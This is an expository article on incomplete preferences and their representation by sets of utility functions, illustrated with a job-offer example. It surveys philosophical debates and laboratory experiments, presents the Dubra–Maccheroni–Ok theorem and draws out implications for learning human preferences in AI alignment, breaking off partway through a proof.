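# Representing incomplete human preferences by sets of utility functions

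## Preferences that leave some options unranked

In economics and decision theory, a person has incomplete preferences when, for some pair of options, she neither prefers one to the other nor finds them equally good. The standard theory of rational choice assumes that no such pairs exist, which lets it represent each person's preferences with a utility function that assigns higher numbers to better outcomes. When her preferences are incomplete, no single function can represent them exactly, but under known conditions a set of functions can. One option is then at least as good as another for her when every function in the set gives it at least as high a number. The subject matters to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act reliably in accordance with people's values, because much of the work there treats a person's values as a utility function that a system should learn and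 maximise.

A woman has several job offers and asks an AI system to choose among them. She is the principal, meaning the person whose preferences the system should serve. Offer A brings a strong career and little free time. Offer B brings the reverse. Offer C is middling on both counts. Offer A− is slightly worse than A on both counts, with, say, marginally duller work and one more late evening a month. She ranks A above A−, but she can't rank either of them against B, even after another week of thinking.

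### What the classical theorem needs

A person's preference relation is the set of all ordered pairs of options $(x, y)$ for which $x$ is at least as good as $y$ for her, written $x \succsim y$. She strictly prefers $x$ to $y$, written $x \succ y$, if $x \succsim y$ holds and $y \succsim x$ does not. She is indifferent between them if both hold, and they are incomparable for her if neither holds. The relation is complete if no two options are incomparable, and transitive if $x \succsim y$ and $y \succsim z$ always imply $x \succsim z$.

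A job may turn out well or badly, so the theory ranks lotteries. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, and a sure outcome is a lottery with one entry. Two more conditions govern how lotteries combine. Independence requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change their ranking. That is, $p \succsim q$ exactly when $\alpha p + (1-\alpha) r \succsim \alpha q + (1-\alpha) r$, for any $\alpha$ above 0 and below 1. For example, if she prefers A to A−, she also prefers a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between A− and C. Continuity rules out outcomes so good or so bad that any chance of them, however small, would outweigh everything else. If $p \succ q \succ r$, then $p$ with a small enough chance of $r$ mixed in is still better than $q$, and $r$ with a small enough chance of $p$ mixed in is still worse than $q$.

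The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that a preference relation over lotteries is complete, transitive, independent and continuous exactly when some utility function $u$ satisfies

$$p \succsim q \iff \sum_x p(x)\,u(x) \;\ge\; \sum_x q(x)\,u(x).$$

The function is unique apart from the choice of a zero and a unit, much as with temperature scales.

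If a utility function $u$ represents a person's preferences, she weakly prefers $x$ to $y$ if and only if $u(x) \geq u(y)$. This requires her preferences to be complete, because of any two real numbers, one is at least as large as the other. Completeness is also needed to construct the utilities. Suppose the best outcome has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0. The utility of an outcome in between is the probability $r$ at which she is indifferent between having it for sure and a lottery with chance $r$ of the best outcome and $1-r$ of the worst. If her preferences are complete, there is exactly one such $r$. If they are incomplete, there may be a whole range of probabilities at which she neither prefers the outcome or the lottery nor is indifferent between them, and nothing in her preferences singles out one of these probabilities as the utility.

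Karni and Vierø (2022), in *Comparative Incompleteness*, measure how incomplete a person's preferences about risk are by the width of a range of sure sums. For a given money lottery, the range contains every sure sum that the person neither prefers to the lottery nor ranks below it. If the person's preferences are complete, there is only one such sum, so the width is zero. Otherwise the sums form an interval, and a wider interval means more incompleteness. They also recall that von Neumann and Morgenstern thought it might be "more realistic" to allow for people who can neither state a preference between two things nor call them equally desirable.

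### Unranked is different from tied

Someone who finds neither A nor B better may not find them equally good either. The small-improvement test distinguishes the two cases. If A and B are equally good for her, any improvement to A, however slight, makes it better than B. If she is still as undecided after a slight improvement, they were not equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* retells the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of a person who could succeed as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. This person may find neither career better, and still not find that a slightly better legal career is better than the musical one.

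In the job example, offer B is tied with neither A nor A−. She ranks A above A−, so if she were indifferent between A− and B, then by transitivity she would rank A above B, but she does not. If she were indifferent between A and B, she would rank B above A−, and she does not do that either.

Karni and Vierø use the same idea to define indifference and noncomparability in terms of strict preference alone. A person is indifferent between two options when the options she strictly prefers to one are the same as those she strictly prefers to the other. Two options are noncomparable when she strictly prefers neither and is not indifferent between them. Here, A− and B are noncomparable because she strictly prefers A to A− but not to B.

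*Objections to the VNM utility theorem, part 2* (2013) points out that a person who doesn't care and a person who cannot decide may both pick at random, which makes the distinction easy to miss. But treating both states as indifference violates transitivity. A− would be tied with B, and B with A, so A− would have to be tied with A, even though she prefers A to A−.

### Must a rational person rank everything?

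Robert Aumann, an economist and game theorist, was the first to build a utility theory without assuming completeness. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1962) called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms. He granted that other axioms also misdescribe what people do, but he found completeness hard to accept even as an ideal. He argued that some comparisons concern highly hypothetical situations that a person will never face, and that she may feel unable to reach an honest decision about them. Some comparisons are too complex for intuition, and some people will make rough statements about their preferences but decline to make precise ones. His example was a man who prefers cocoa to a lottery with a 75% chance of coffee and a 25% chance of tea, prefers the lottery when those odds are swapped, and is unwilling to name the exact odds at which he would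 switch.

The cocoa example seems the strongest of these. The cocoa drinker knows all the drinks well, and the woman with the job offers faces the choice now and understands both jobs. A defender of completeness therefore can't dismiss either case by answering that hypothetical choices don't matter until they become real, or that complex ones can be settled with more thought or better advice. Karni and Vierø add a medical case in which one treatment offers 20 years of life at 70% quality and another offers 15 years at 90%. The first gives 14 quality-adjusted years and the second 13.5, but a patient has no obligation to treat quality-adjusted years as what she cares about.

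People can choose an option without first deciding that it is at least as good as every other. This answers another defence of completeness as an ideal, which is that people must eventually act and will be stuck unless deliberation ends with a full ranking, even if it begins with gaps. A separate and more serious question for defenders of completeness to raise is whether habitually choosing without a full ranking exposes a person to losses through a series of swaps.

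### Does every choice reveal a preference?

Some economists would say that this discussion is pointless, because the woman must take some job and whichever she takes is the one she prefers. This argument rests on the theory of revealed preference, which goes back to Paul Samuelson and is used to infer what people prefer from what they choose. *Rationality in Economics* traces the theory from consumer demand to Kenneth Arrow's 1959 extension, which covers choices from any finite set of options, and to Sydney Afriat's 1967 procedure for testing whether a list of purchases is consistent with some preference ordering. On this approach completeness looks almost trivial, because anyone who is offered two things and made to choose will pick one.

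But suppose the deadline for B falls on Tuesday. She can't decide between A and B, and takes B. On Wednesday B falls through, someone offers it to her again alongside A−, and she takes A−. If both choices revealed preferences, A− would be at least as good for her as B, and B at least as good as A. By transitivity, A− would be at least as good as A, which she rejects without hesitation. The simpler reading is that at least one of the choices expressed no ranking and she made it only because she had to choose, though one could also conclude that she is irrational.

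The reply has a limit, because if she had taken B both times, her choices would have matched those of someone who ranks B first, A second and A− third. A single choice between two options can never refute completeness. Detecting a gap in someone's ranking requires offering more options, such as letting a coin decide, and experimenters have tried this.

Whether preferences are complete also depends on what "preference" means. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues note in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that people use the word for a disposition to choose one thing over another, for liking one more, and for an all-things-considered judgment in its favour. Under the first meaning, completeness is almost automatic. Under the last, it is a substantial claim that a person can compare every pair of options. The woman asked the AI system for help because she could not settle the choice by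 her own judgment, so what she chooses under a deadline is a poor guide to what would serve her. A revealed-preference theorist can stipulate the first meaning, but that gives an assistant no reason to treat those choices as her considered view.

### Why a pair might be unranked

Philosophers have argued for decades about what explains such pairs. They mostly discuss which option is better, while economists discuss which one a person prefers, but the cases are the same. The terminology is inconsistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reserves "incomparable" for pairs that stand in no positive value relation, while Raz used "incomparable" and "incommensurable" interchangeably. In the theory of preference relations, "incomparable" means only that neither option is at least as good as the other, which is compatible with all the explanations below.

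The oldest explanation for unranked options is that they serve values with no common scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone choosing between a democratic country, where she risks severe poverty, and a secure one with no political freedoms. There is no way to convert units of freedom into units of income. The lack of a common scale makes gaps in a ranking possible, but it does not explain where they fall, because people can often rank options without one. For example, salaries aside, a brilliant career with long holidays is clearly better than a dull one without them.

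Ruth Chang argued in *The possibility of parity* (2002) that two things can be "on a par", a fourth relation in addition to better, worse and equally good. *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice* (Chang 2005) summarises her argument, which proceeds by elimination. In certain hard cases, we are not ignorant of which ordinary relation holds, and the case is not borderline. None of the three ordinary relations holds, yet the items are comparable, so a fourth relation must hold. She thinks the difference between parity and incomparability matters for choice. If two careers were incomparable, she finds it plausible that no choice between them could be justified, whereas reasons still apply to a choice between careers on a par.

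John Broome thinks that the hard cases are just vague ones. *Is incommensurability vagueness?* (Broome, 1997) compares an adventurous career with a series of secure ones that differ only in pay. The secure career is better if its pay is very high and worse if its pay is very low, but there is a zone in between with no determinate answer. Broome argued that if it were definite throughout this zone that neither career is better, the zone would have implausibly sharp edges. If the upper edge were blurred, then for some secure job it would be false that the adventurous career is better, but not false that the secure job is better. Broome held that this asymmetry is enough to make the secure job better outright, a step he called the collapsing principle, so the edge cannot be blurred.

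He has since retreated from part of it. In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, Broome accepts a counterexample from Luke Elson, who prefers any large country to any country that isn't large as a holiday destination and cares about nothing else. France is borderline large and Ireland definitely is not. The collapsing principle implies that France is definitely the better destination, but that would require France to be definitely large. Broome regards the example as contrived and still thinks the principle may hold in common cases. He keeps the view itself, which he states in terms of "sharpenings", the different precise meanings that a vague word could take. One option is definitely better when it is better on every sharpening. Mathematicians require the same unanimity when they represent incomplete preferences by a set of utility functions.

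Chang's main objection to treating hard comparisons as vague, in *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, is that stipulation can settle a vague case but not a hard one. If it is vague whether a man is bald, we can stipulate that he is, and no question remains. If we stipulate that investment banking is a better career than interior design, how the two compare is as open as before. That does describe how such choices feel, but a defender of vagueness might say that the feeling arises because a career matters much more to someone's life than who counts as bald.

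According to *The small improvement argument* (2008), the small-improvement test cannot distinguish strict incomparability from vagueness in the words "better", "worse" and "equally good". This objection has force against a theory of value, because the test starts from the claim that neither option is better, and that claim is not definitely true if "better" is vague. The objection is weaker against the claim about preferences. The woman ranks A above A− and does not rank B against either, whether the two jobs are on a par or the word "better" is vague. This description of her preferences would be wrong only if she had a ranking and did not know it.

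### No function to match

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call a common view of alignment with one person "preference matching". On this view, the system should act to maximise the satisfaction of her preferences, which in practice means finding the utility or reward function behind them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues count reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a system on people's comparisons of its outputs, among the methods that assume such a function exists.

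A utility function for the job offers must give A a higher number than A−. The number it gives B must then be above that of A−, below that of A, or both. Every such function therefore ranks B strictly against at least one of the two, but she ranks it against neither.

Allowing for noise in her choices doesn't remove the difficulty. The usual noisy model has her choose an option $c$ with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta U(c))$, where $\beta$ measures how reliably she picks the better option. Suppose she chooses A over A− 99% of the time, but chooses B half the time when it is paired with either of them. The even splits require A, B and A− to have the same utility, but the 99% requires a gap between A and A− of $\ln 99 \approx 4.6$, in units of $1/\beta$. If B lies halfway between them, the model predicts that she chooses A over B about 91% of the time, and B over A− just as often. Moving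 B closer to either one improves one prediction and worsens the other.

Utility functions are therefore "at best, *approximate* representations" of what people prefer, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues put it. Beyond a certain point, more observations of this woman would not improve the approximation. An AI system told to find and maximise her utility function cannot succeed, because she doesn't have one.

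## Experimental evidence that people's preferences are incomplete

The woman with the job offers is invented, but economists have looked for real people with incomplete preferences in the laboratory since the 1980s. Ordinary experiments cannot identify them because subjects have to pick an option. Danan (2005) points out in *Dissertation Abstract* that choices reveal preferences directly only if the preferences are complete.

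Inconsistent choices are not a reliable sign of incomplete preferences either. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, analysed an experiment in which 154 subjects repeatedly divided a budget among three securities. Each security paid out in one of three possible states of the world, and subjects knew the probability of only one state. Only 20 subjects (13%) made choices perfectly consistent with maximising some well-behaved utility function. This doesn't show that the other 87% had incomplete preferences, because a few careless entries are enough to fail such a strict test. A subject who had no idea what she wanted would also pass if she always bought equal amounts of all three securities.

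Experimenters test for incomplete preferences by giving subjects alternatives to choosing, such as paying to postpone the choice, letting a coin decide, or reporting that they can't rank the options. But subjects with complete preferences might also do any of these things. They may flip a coin because they are indifferent or like randomness, and they may postpone a choice to save effort or learn more. Experimenters also need to distinguish incomplete beliefs, where a subject can't say how likely the outcomes are, from incomplete tastes, where she can't weigh the outcomes themselves.

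### Paying to postpone

Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022), in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, repeat a story about the economist Thomas Schelling. He found two attractive encyclopedias in a bookshop, had trouble choosing between them, and bought neither, although he would happily have bought one if it had been the only encyclopedia there.

Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006), in *Are preferences complete?*, tested for incompleteness by having subjects compare lotteries with sure amounts of money and letting them postpone the choice to a later session at a small cost. An indifferent subject has no reason to pay for a delay, because either option will do. Danan and Ziegelmeyer concluded that preferences are "significantly incomplete". Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, object that this conclusion assumes a link between incompleteness and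 a preference for flexibility. A subject who can rank everything today may still pay to postpone the choice if she thinks her tastes could change before the later session.

Costa-Gomes and colleagues ran experiments with real goods at the University of St Andrews. They showed subjects every menu of two to five headsets from a set of five. The headsets cost about the same but were hard to compare. For example, the only wireless one came from a little-known brand. One group had to choose from every menu, while the other could also select "I'm not choosing now". At the end, the experimenters drew one menu for each subject, who had to make a final choice from it. One subject in four won the headset they chose. In the second of the two main experiments, winners started with £8. They lost 50p if they had deferred at that menu, and £6 if they switched from a headset they had chosen earlier. *Revealed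 Incomplete Preferences* (Nielsen and Rigotti, 2022) reports in its review of this literature that 35% of subjects deferred at least once.

The headsets involved no gambles, so the hesitation was mostly about tastes, apart from doubts about how good each headset was. In the first experiment, subjects knew they could try the headsets on before the final choice, so they may have deferred to buy information. The second experiment removed this possibility.

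Effort is harder to rule out as a reason for deferring. A subject who deferred lost the 50p only if the experimenters drew that menu, a 1 in 26 chance, and she was among the one in four subjects who won. On average, one deferral cost her about half a penny, which some people would pay to avoid comparing five headsets. Deferring also protected her from the £6 charge, so it was worth the 50p to anyone who saw more than a 1 in 12 chance that she would otherwise pay to switch.

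The choices subjects did make are better evidence. Subjects who were free to defer generally chose more consistently than those who weren't. For most subjects who deferred, a model in which a person with incomplete preferences chooses only when one option is best also fitted their behaviour better than utility maximisation did. These subjects also scored higher on a questionnaire about indecisiveness. The effort explanation remains possible, because someone who skips the hard menus to save effort will also make fewer mistakes. Costa-Gomes and colleagues acknowledge that deferral alone cannot identify incomplete preferences. They also found some evidence that subjects who had to choose became more consistent during the experiment without any new information, so people may be able to form some of their missing preferences with a little thought.

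### Coin flips and small improvements

Cettolin and Riedl combined a coin flip with a version of the small-improvement test. Their 55 subjects, mostly economics and business students at Maastricht University, chose between two urns, each with 100 red and black balls. They won €15 if they drew a ball of their own colour. They knew the mix of colours in one urn but not in the other. The number of winning balls in the known urn fell from 100 to 0 in steps of five over the 21 rows of a table. In each row, subjects could pick an urn or let a fair random device pick for them.

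A subject who thinks that the unknown urn holds 42 winning balls will pick the known urn when it has 45 and the unknown one when it has 40. If she thinks that the unknown urn holds exactly 40, she is indifferent when the known one also has 40, but prefers one of the urns when the known one has five more or five fewer. The standard theories of choice with complete preferences therefore predict at most one coin flip. Cettolin and Riedl set aside 20 subjects who had made plainly bad choices in the first or last row, such as turning down a certain win. Of the remaining 35, 48% flipped the coin at least twice, mostly in neighbouring rows. One would expect this from a subject who thinks that the unknown urn holds somewhere between 33 and 47 winning balls, because she can't rank the two urns when the known one has 35, 40 or 45.

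To check whether these subjects were careless or found a difference of five balls too small to matter, Cettolin and Riedl gave a new group the same table with a sure €7.50 in place of the unknown urn. Of the subjects they analysed, 90% flipped the coin at most once. The steps were evidently large enough to matter, so the incompleteness in the original experiment seems to lie in beliefs about the unknown urn rather than in tastes for risk. For a third group, they raised the unknown urn's prize to €20. A subject with a range of probabilities in mind should then flip the coin in rows where the known urn has more winning balls, and the coin flips did shift toward those rows.

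Cubitt, Navarro-Martinez and Starmer found far more hesitation about lotteries with known odds. In their 2015 experiment, subjects compared a fixed lottery with a sure sum that rose in small steps, and could mark the rows in which they were unsure. Nielsen and Rigotti report that 87% did so. However, subjects also had to name a single point at which they would switch, and Costa-Gomes and colleagues note that only this point, not the marks, affected their pay. Many more people seem willing to call themselves unsure than to let a coin decide, and it isn't obvious which is the better measure.

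### Hedging

A person with complete preferences can also have a good reason to flip a coin. Suppose she can bet on red or black when a ball is drawn from an urn of red and black balls in unknown proportions, and she dislikes not knowing the odds. If a fair coin decides which colour she bets on, her chance of winning is 50% whatever the urn contains. She may therefore rank the coin flip above both bets even though her preferences are complete. Economists call such preferences convex, meaning that if two options are each at least as good as a third, so is any mixture of the two.

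In the published version of their work, *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2019) tried to separate hedging from incompleteness. They measured how much subjects would pay for the coin flip, assuming that someone who wants to hedge will pay something. Among the subjects who had flipped the coin repeatedly, about half behaved in line with incomplete preferences and about a third in line with a taste for randomising. The behaviour of the rest fitted both. About half of all participants had flipped the coin repeatedly, so incompleteness is the only good explanation for the behaviour of roughly a quarter of all participants.

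Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) devised a stricter test in *Difficult Decisions*. In each of 12 rounds, 218 undergraduates at the University of Toronto bet on which of two shapes was larger, for a prize of 30 Canadian dollars. They could bet on the left shape or the right one, or choose a random mixture of the two bets. They also compared each bet with lotteries that had a known chance of the same prize. A subject could name one probability above which she would take the lottery instead of the bet, or an interval of probabilities within which a coin flip would decide.

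Suppose a subject names the interval from 45% to 55% for both bets. When the lottery offers a 55% chance, she has chosen a coin flip between the left bet and the lottery over the lottery itself. If her preferences are complete, the coin flip must be at least as good for her. The same goes for the coin flip between the right bet and the lottery. If her preferences are also convex, an even mixture of these two coin flips must be at least as good as the lottery too. This mixture gives her the left bet a quarter of the time, the right bet a quarter of the time and the lottery half of the time. Exactly one of the two bets wins, so her overall chance of the prize is

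$$\tfrac{1}{4}\cdot 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 0.55 = 0.525.$$

She would therefore have to find a 52.5% chance of the prize at least as good as a 55% chance, which is absurd. If her preferences need not be complete, there is no contradiction, because she may have flipped the coin without finding it at least as good as the lottery.

Subjects mixed the two bets in 63% of rounds. Indifference could explain 32% of these cases and convex preferences another 38%. The remaining 30% didn't fit any of the kinds of complete preferences that Halevy and colleagues tested. They regard this share as a lower bound, since someone with incomplete preferences can give answers that happen to fit a complete ranking. Seventy-three percent of subjects gave, in at least one round, answers that no complete and convex preferences could explain, and 42% did so in three or more rounds.

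Two of the rounds show the difference between indifference and incompleteness. One had a pair of squares and the other a pair of rectangles with almost exactly the same areas. Subjects were about equally good at picking the larger shape, with 58% right for the squares and 55% for the rectangles. But 50% of them gave each bet on the squares a single probability of 50%, and only 18% did so for the rectangles. For the rectangles, 54% named at least one interval. A subject can compare two squares by the length of one side, but to compare two rectangles she has to weigh width against height.

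This experiment detects incompleteness only in beliefs, because everybody wants to win and the only question is which shape is larger. The best-known experiments on tastes are by Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva, who used lotteries with known odds. In 2017, they gave subjects the same choice several times, and Nielsen and Rigotti report that 70% varied their answers. Subjects were often willing to pay a little for a random choice, which someone who was indifferent would not do. In later work, Agranov and Ortoleva let subjects set the probability of receiving each option, and between 50% and 75% randomised over a range of values. They cautioned that these choices could also come from complete preferences that violate independence. Independence rules out strictly preferring a random mixture of two options to both of them, but many people's preferences may not satisfy it.

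Noise may also explain some choices that look like evidence of incomplete preferences. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) note that in many experiments, people chose differently when they faced the same risky decision again. In *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney compared three explanations of why people mix options and found that stochastic choice, in which a person's choices vary at random, explained most of the mixing, while incomplete preferences explained only a small share.

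### Letting people say that they don't know

The most direct way to test whether people's preferences are incomplete is to ask them. In the 1980s, Cohen and colleagues offered subjects an "I do not know" option, and about 10% of them showed indecision. But the experimenter chose for subjects who used this option, which may have led some to avoid it.

Nielsen and Rigotti designed a payment scheme to avoid this problem. They recruited 639 Americans online and showed them pairs of gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One gamble paid $14 if it wasn't a verb and $2 if it was. Subjects could rank either gamble higher, rank them exactly the same, or answer "I don't know how I rank" them. An algorithm estimated each subject's preferences from her answers, leaving out the pairs that she couldn't rank, and then picked a gamble for her from a pair she had never seen. Everyone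 received $5, and one in ten had a chance of a bonus, which averaged about $12. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers of AI systems that learn from human comparisons commonly discard unranked pairs too.

In this experiment, 39% of subjects said at least once that they didn't know, but subjects as a whole gave that answer for only about 3% of pairs. Those who gave it at least once did so for an average of just 3.3 of their 50 pairs.

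Subjects seem to have understood how "I don't know" differs from indifference. When they compared a gamble with itself, 93% reported indifference and fewer than 1% said they didn't know. They tended to report indifference between gambles with similar payoffs, and to say they didn't know when the payoffs were far apart. They probably didn't choose "I don't know" out of laziness, because it took longer on average than any other answer. It took 10.5 seconds, compared with 8.8 for a strict preference, although this difference was not quite significant.

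The pattern of unranked gambles also mostly fit a theory of incomplete preferences. If a subject cannot rank gamble $p$ against gamble $r$, she shouldn't prefer $r$ to a third gamble that pays at least as much as $p$ in every case. When subjects strictly preferred one of $r$ and the third gamble to the other, they preferred the third gamble 87% of the time. If the third gamble instead pays less than $p$, she shouldn't prefer it to $r$, and this prediction held 78% of the time.

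Halevy and colleagues criticise the payment scheme because it doesn't guarantee that honest answers pay best, and because subjects cannot teach the algorithm that they would like to randomise. Nielsen and Rigotti accept that the scheme is imperfect in theory, but found little sign that subjects tried to manipulate it. They got similar results with two quite different algorithms. Of the subjects who never said "I don't know", fewer than 1% gave distrust of the algorithm as their reason.

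Subjects also faced the same pairs again without the option of indifference or "I don't know", and they reversed 14% of the strict preferences they had stated in the other part of the experiment. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that these reversals reveal gaps in subjects' preferences that they aren't aware of. On this reading, 98% of subjects have incomplete preferences. But this figure is weak evidence of incompleteness, because random mistakes could also produce it. A subject stated about 45 strict preferences, and if everyone reversed each of them at random with a probability of 14%, more than 99% of subjects would have at least one reversal. Subjects made mistakes even in easy cases. When one gamble paid strictly more whatever the word was, they ranked it higher only 89% of the time.

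More tellingly, the pairs that some subjects reversed most often were also the pairs that others most often said they couldn't rank, with correlations of about 0.8. Even this could mean only that difficult pairs produce both mistakes and admissions of doubt.

Nielsen and Rigotti attribute most of the incompleteness to tastes. Among subjects who were unsure how likely a verb was, 43% left some pair unranked, but so did 36% of those who were sure and 37% of new subjects who were told the exact probability. This appears to contradict Cettolin and Riedl, who found incompleteness mainly in beliefs, but the tasks were different. Both urns in the Maastricht experiment offered the same €15, so subjects only had to decide which was more likely to pay out. The word-of-the-day gambles paid different amounts, so subjects also had to weigh a larger prize against a safer one. They seldom failed to do so,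 which is consistent with how rarely the Maastricht students flipped a coin between a known urn and a sure sum.

### From gambles to careers

The share of people with incomplete preferences ranges from about 10% to 87% across these experiments, excluding the reversals. Much of this spread comes from differences in method. Most of these figures count anyone who showed incompleteness once or twice, so they rise with the number of questions. They also rise when subjects can admit doubt without penalty. The share of unranked pairs is more informative, but it depends on which pairs the experimenters choose. Nielsen and Rigotti picked gambles that they expected to be hard to rank, yet found that only 3% of pairs were unranked. In the Toronto experiment, where subjects named intervals, no complete and convex preferences could explain the answers in about one round in six. It seems safe to conclude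 that a substantial minority of people leave some pairs unranked even among simple bets for small sums, and that people can rank most such pairs.

None of these experiments involved a choice as important as choosing a career, but some results suggest that unranked pairs are more common in such choices. Subjects had more trouble with gambles that were far apart and with shapes that differed in two dimensions, and two jobs usually differ in many ways. Nielsen and Rigotti also ran a version with 200 new subjects in which they hid some of the payoffs and wrote others as long sums. The share who said at least once that they didn't know rose to 76%. But this version is a poor model of the woman with the job offers. She knows what both jobs are like, while the missing numbers and a calculator would have resolved most of these subjects' doubts.

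There are also reasons to expect fewer gaps in people's preferences over large choices. Someone who stands to win €15 has little reason to work out exactly what she thinks of an urn, whereas people spend weeks thinking about a job and ask their friends for advice. The headset experiment suggests that even an hour or so of practice may make choices more consistent. Nobody has measured whether the greater complexity of life choices outweighs the extra care people take over them. Laboratory methods don't carry over easily, because an experimenter can't assign careers at random or ask the same person to choose one fifty times.

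## Representing the preference exactly by a set of utility functions

An exact account of a person's preferences has to record the pairs of options she leaves unranked as well as the pairs she ranks. In 1944, von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote that a mathematical theory is still possible if people can't always compare two options, but that it leads to a "many-dimensional vector concept of utility". They thought this was more complicated and less satisfactory than a single number, and didn't work out the details. Aumann remarked in 1962 that the details had never been published. He guessed that von Neumann and Morgenstern meant to give each lottery a list of numbers, but he couldn't see how to do it.

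Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, carried it out, and a 2002 draft of their paper describes the result as a formal version of Aumann's guess. They replace the single utility function with a set of functions, written $U$ and called the utility set here. The set is a multi-utility representation of a person's preferences if, for all lotteries $p$ and $q$,

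$$p \succsim q \iff E_p(u) \ge E_q(u) \ \text{ for every } u \in U,$$

where $E_p(u)$ is the expected utility of $p$ according to $u$. When the functions disagree about two lotteries, the person doesn't rank them.

### Two functions for four jobs

Two utility functions are enough to represent the preferences of the woman with the job offers. Both depend on her career and her free time, but one gives more weight to her career and the other to her free time.

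| Offer | Career-weighted | Home-weighted |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 |
| A− | 9 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 10 |
| C | 5 | 5 |

The career-weighted function ranks the offers A, A−, C, B, and the home-weighted function ranks them B, C, A, A−. Only A and A− are in the same order in both rankings, so she prefers A to A− and leaves the other five pairs unranked. She would be indifferent between A and another job only if that job also had the numbers 10 and 2.

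The numbers also measure how much A would have to improve to end her indecision. She still does not rank a slightly better version of A against B. For A to become at least as good as B, its home-weighted number would have to rise from 2 to 10, an increase eight times the gap between A− and A.

Now suppose a fair coin decides between A and B. The career-weighted function gives this lottery $\tfrac12 \cdot 10 + \tfrac12 \cdot 2 = 6$, and the home-weighted function gives it $\tfrac12 \cdot 2 + \tfrac12 \cdot 10 = 6$. Both values are above C's 5, so she prefers the coin toss to C, even though she ranks neither A nor B against C. The same is true of a biased coin whenever the chance of A is between three-eighths and five-eighths. Once the coin lands, she has either A or B, and she no longer prefers what she has to C.

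Some theories of incomplete preferences don't allow this pattern. Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, notes that Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti represent preferences with intervals of utility instead of a set of functions. Their axioms imply that if three lotteries are all unranked against each other, an even mixture of two of them is never better than the third. A set of functions allows the mixture to be better, as it is here, because the coin toss is better under either way of weighing career against home.

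### What the theorem requires

It is easy to derive a preference relation from two functions. Dubra and colleagues answered the harder question of which preference relations can be derived from some set of functions. They allowed the possible prizes to form any compact metric space, which is a set with a distance between prizes in which every infinite sequence has a subsequence that converges to a prize in the set. Every finite set of prizes qualifies, and so does the set of all sums of money from zero to a million pounds.

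According to the theorem, a transitive and reflexive preference relation over lotteries on such a set satisfies independence and continuity exactly when it has a multi-utility representation by a closed and convex set of continuous functions. Reflexive means that every lottery is at least as good as itself. A convex set contains every weighted average of its members, and a closed set contains the limits of its members. Adding all weighted averages of the two functions for the jobs gives a closed and convex set. This larger set represents the same preferences, because if both functions give $p$ at least as high a number as $q$, so does every weighted average of them.

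One half of the theorem is easy to verify. Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, multiplies both expected utilities by the same positive factor and adds the same amount to each. Every function therefore ranks the mixtures as it ranked the original lotteries, so independence holds. The other half requires deriving the functions from someone's preferences.

Dubra and colleagues' continuity condition requires rankings to hold in the limit. If lotteries $p_1, p_2, \ldots$ approach $p$, lotteries $q_1, q_2, \ldots$ approach $q$, and each $p_n$ is at least as good as $q_n$, then $p$ must be at least as good as $q$. If a person with complete preferences satisfies independence and there are finitely many prizes, this is equivalent to the continuity condition in the classical theorem. If her preferences are incomplete, they can satisfy the limit condition but violate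 the classical one. Suppose offer A+ is A with a grander job title, and has the numbers 11 and 2. The woman prefers A+ to A, and A to A−. The classical condition requires A+ with a small enough chance of A− mixed in to still be better than A. But a chance $\varepsilon$ of A− lowers the home-weighted number to $2 - \varepsilon$, which is below A's number however small $\varepsilon$ is, so the mixture and A are unranked.

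Evren assumes that every strict preference survives small enough changes in the probabilities, a continuity condition closer to the classical one. He obtains a set in which each function gives the preferred lottery a strictly higher number. The sets that Dubra and colleagues obtain typically include functions that don't, such as the home-weighted function, which gives A+ and A the same number. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, note that a relation with independence and both kinds of continuity must be complete, unless it contains no strict preferences.

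Independence is a substantial assumption too. McCarthy and colleagues point out that few people would satisfy it if mixing meant combining coffee, milk and sugar in a cup. Someone may like coffee with milk better than either drink alone. The argument for independence is that a person receives only one of a lottery's outcomes, so the outcomes don't combine. People still violate independence in experiments, and the theorem doesn't describe their preferences when they do.

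A well-known preference relation of this kind compares money lotteries by first-order stochastic dominance. One lottery is at least as good as another if, for every sum, it offers at least as high a chance of winning that sum or more. The utility set consists of every function that never falls as the sum rises. Someone with exactly these preferences wants more money and has no settled attitude to risk. She prefers a sure £50 to a coin toss between £50 and nothing, but doesn't rank the sure £50 against a coin toss between £100 and nothing. Dubra and colleagues show in their draft that for anyone who respects stochastic dominance and satisfies the other axioms, the utility set can consist entirely of functions that never fall, with at least one that rises between any two sums.

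### From preferences to functions

The proof uses a geometric idea that Aumann used in 1962. With finitely many outcomes, subtracting the probabilities in $q$ from those in $p$ gives a list of numbers that sum to zero. Each number is the change in one outcome's probability when $p$ replaces $q$. For example, replacing C with a fair coin toss between A and B lowers the probability of C by 1 and raises the probabilities of A and B by 1/2 each.

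Independence implies that only the direction of this shift matters. Suppose that $r \succsim s$, and that $p - q = \lambda (r - s)$ for some positive number $\lambda$. Rearranging this equation and dividing by $1 + \lambda$ gives

$$\tfrac{1}{1+\lambda}\, p + \tfrac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\, s \;=\; \tfrac{1}{1+\lambda}\, q + \tfrac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\, r.$$

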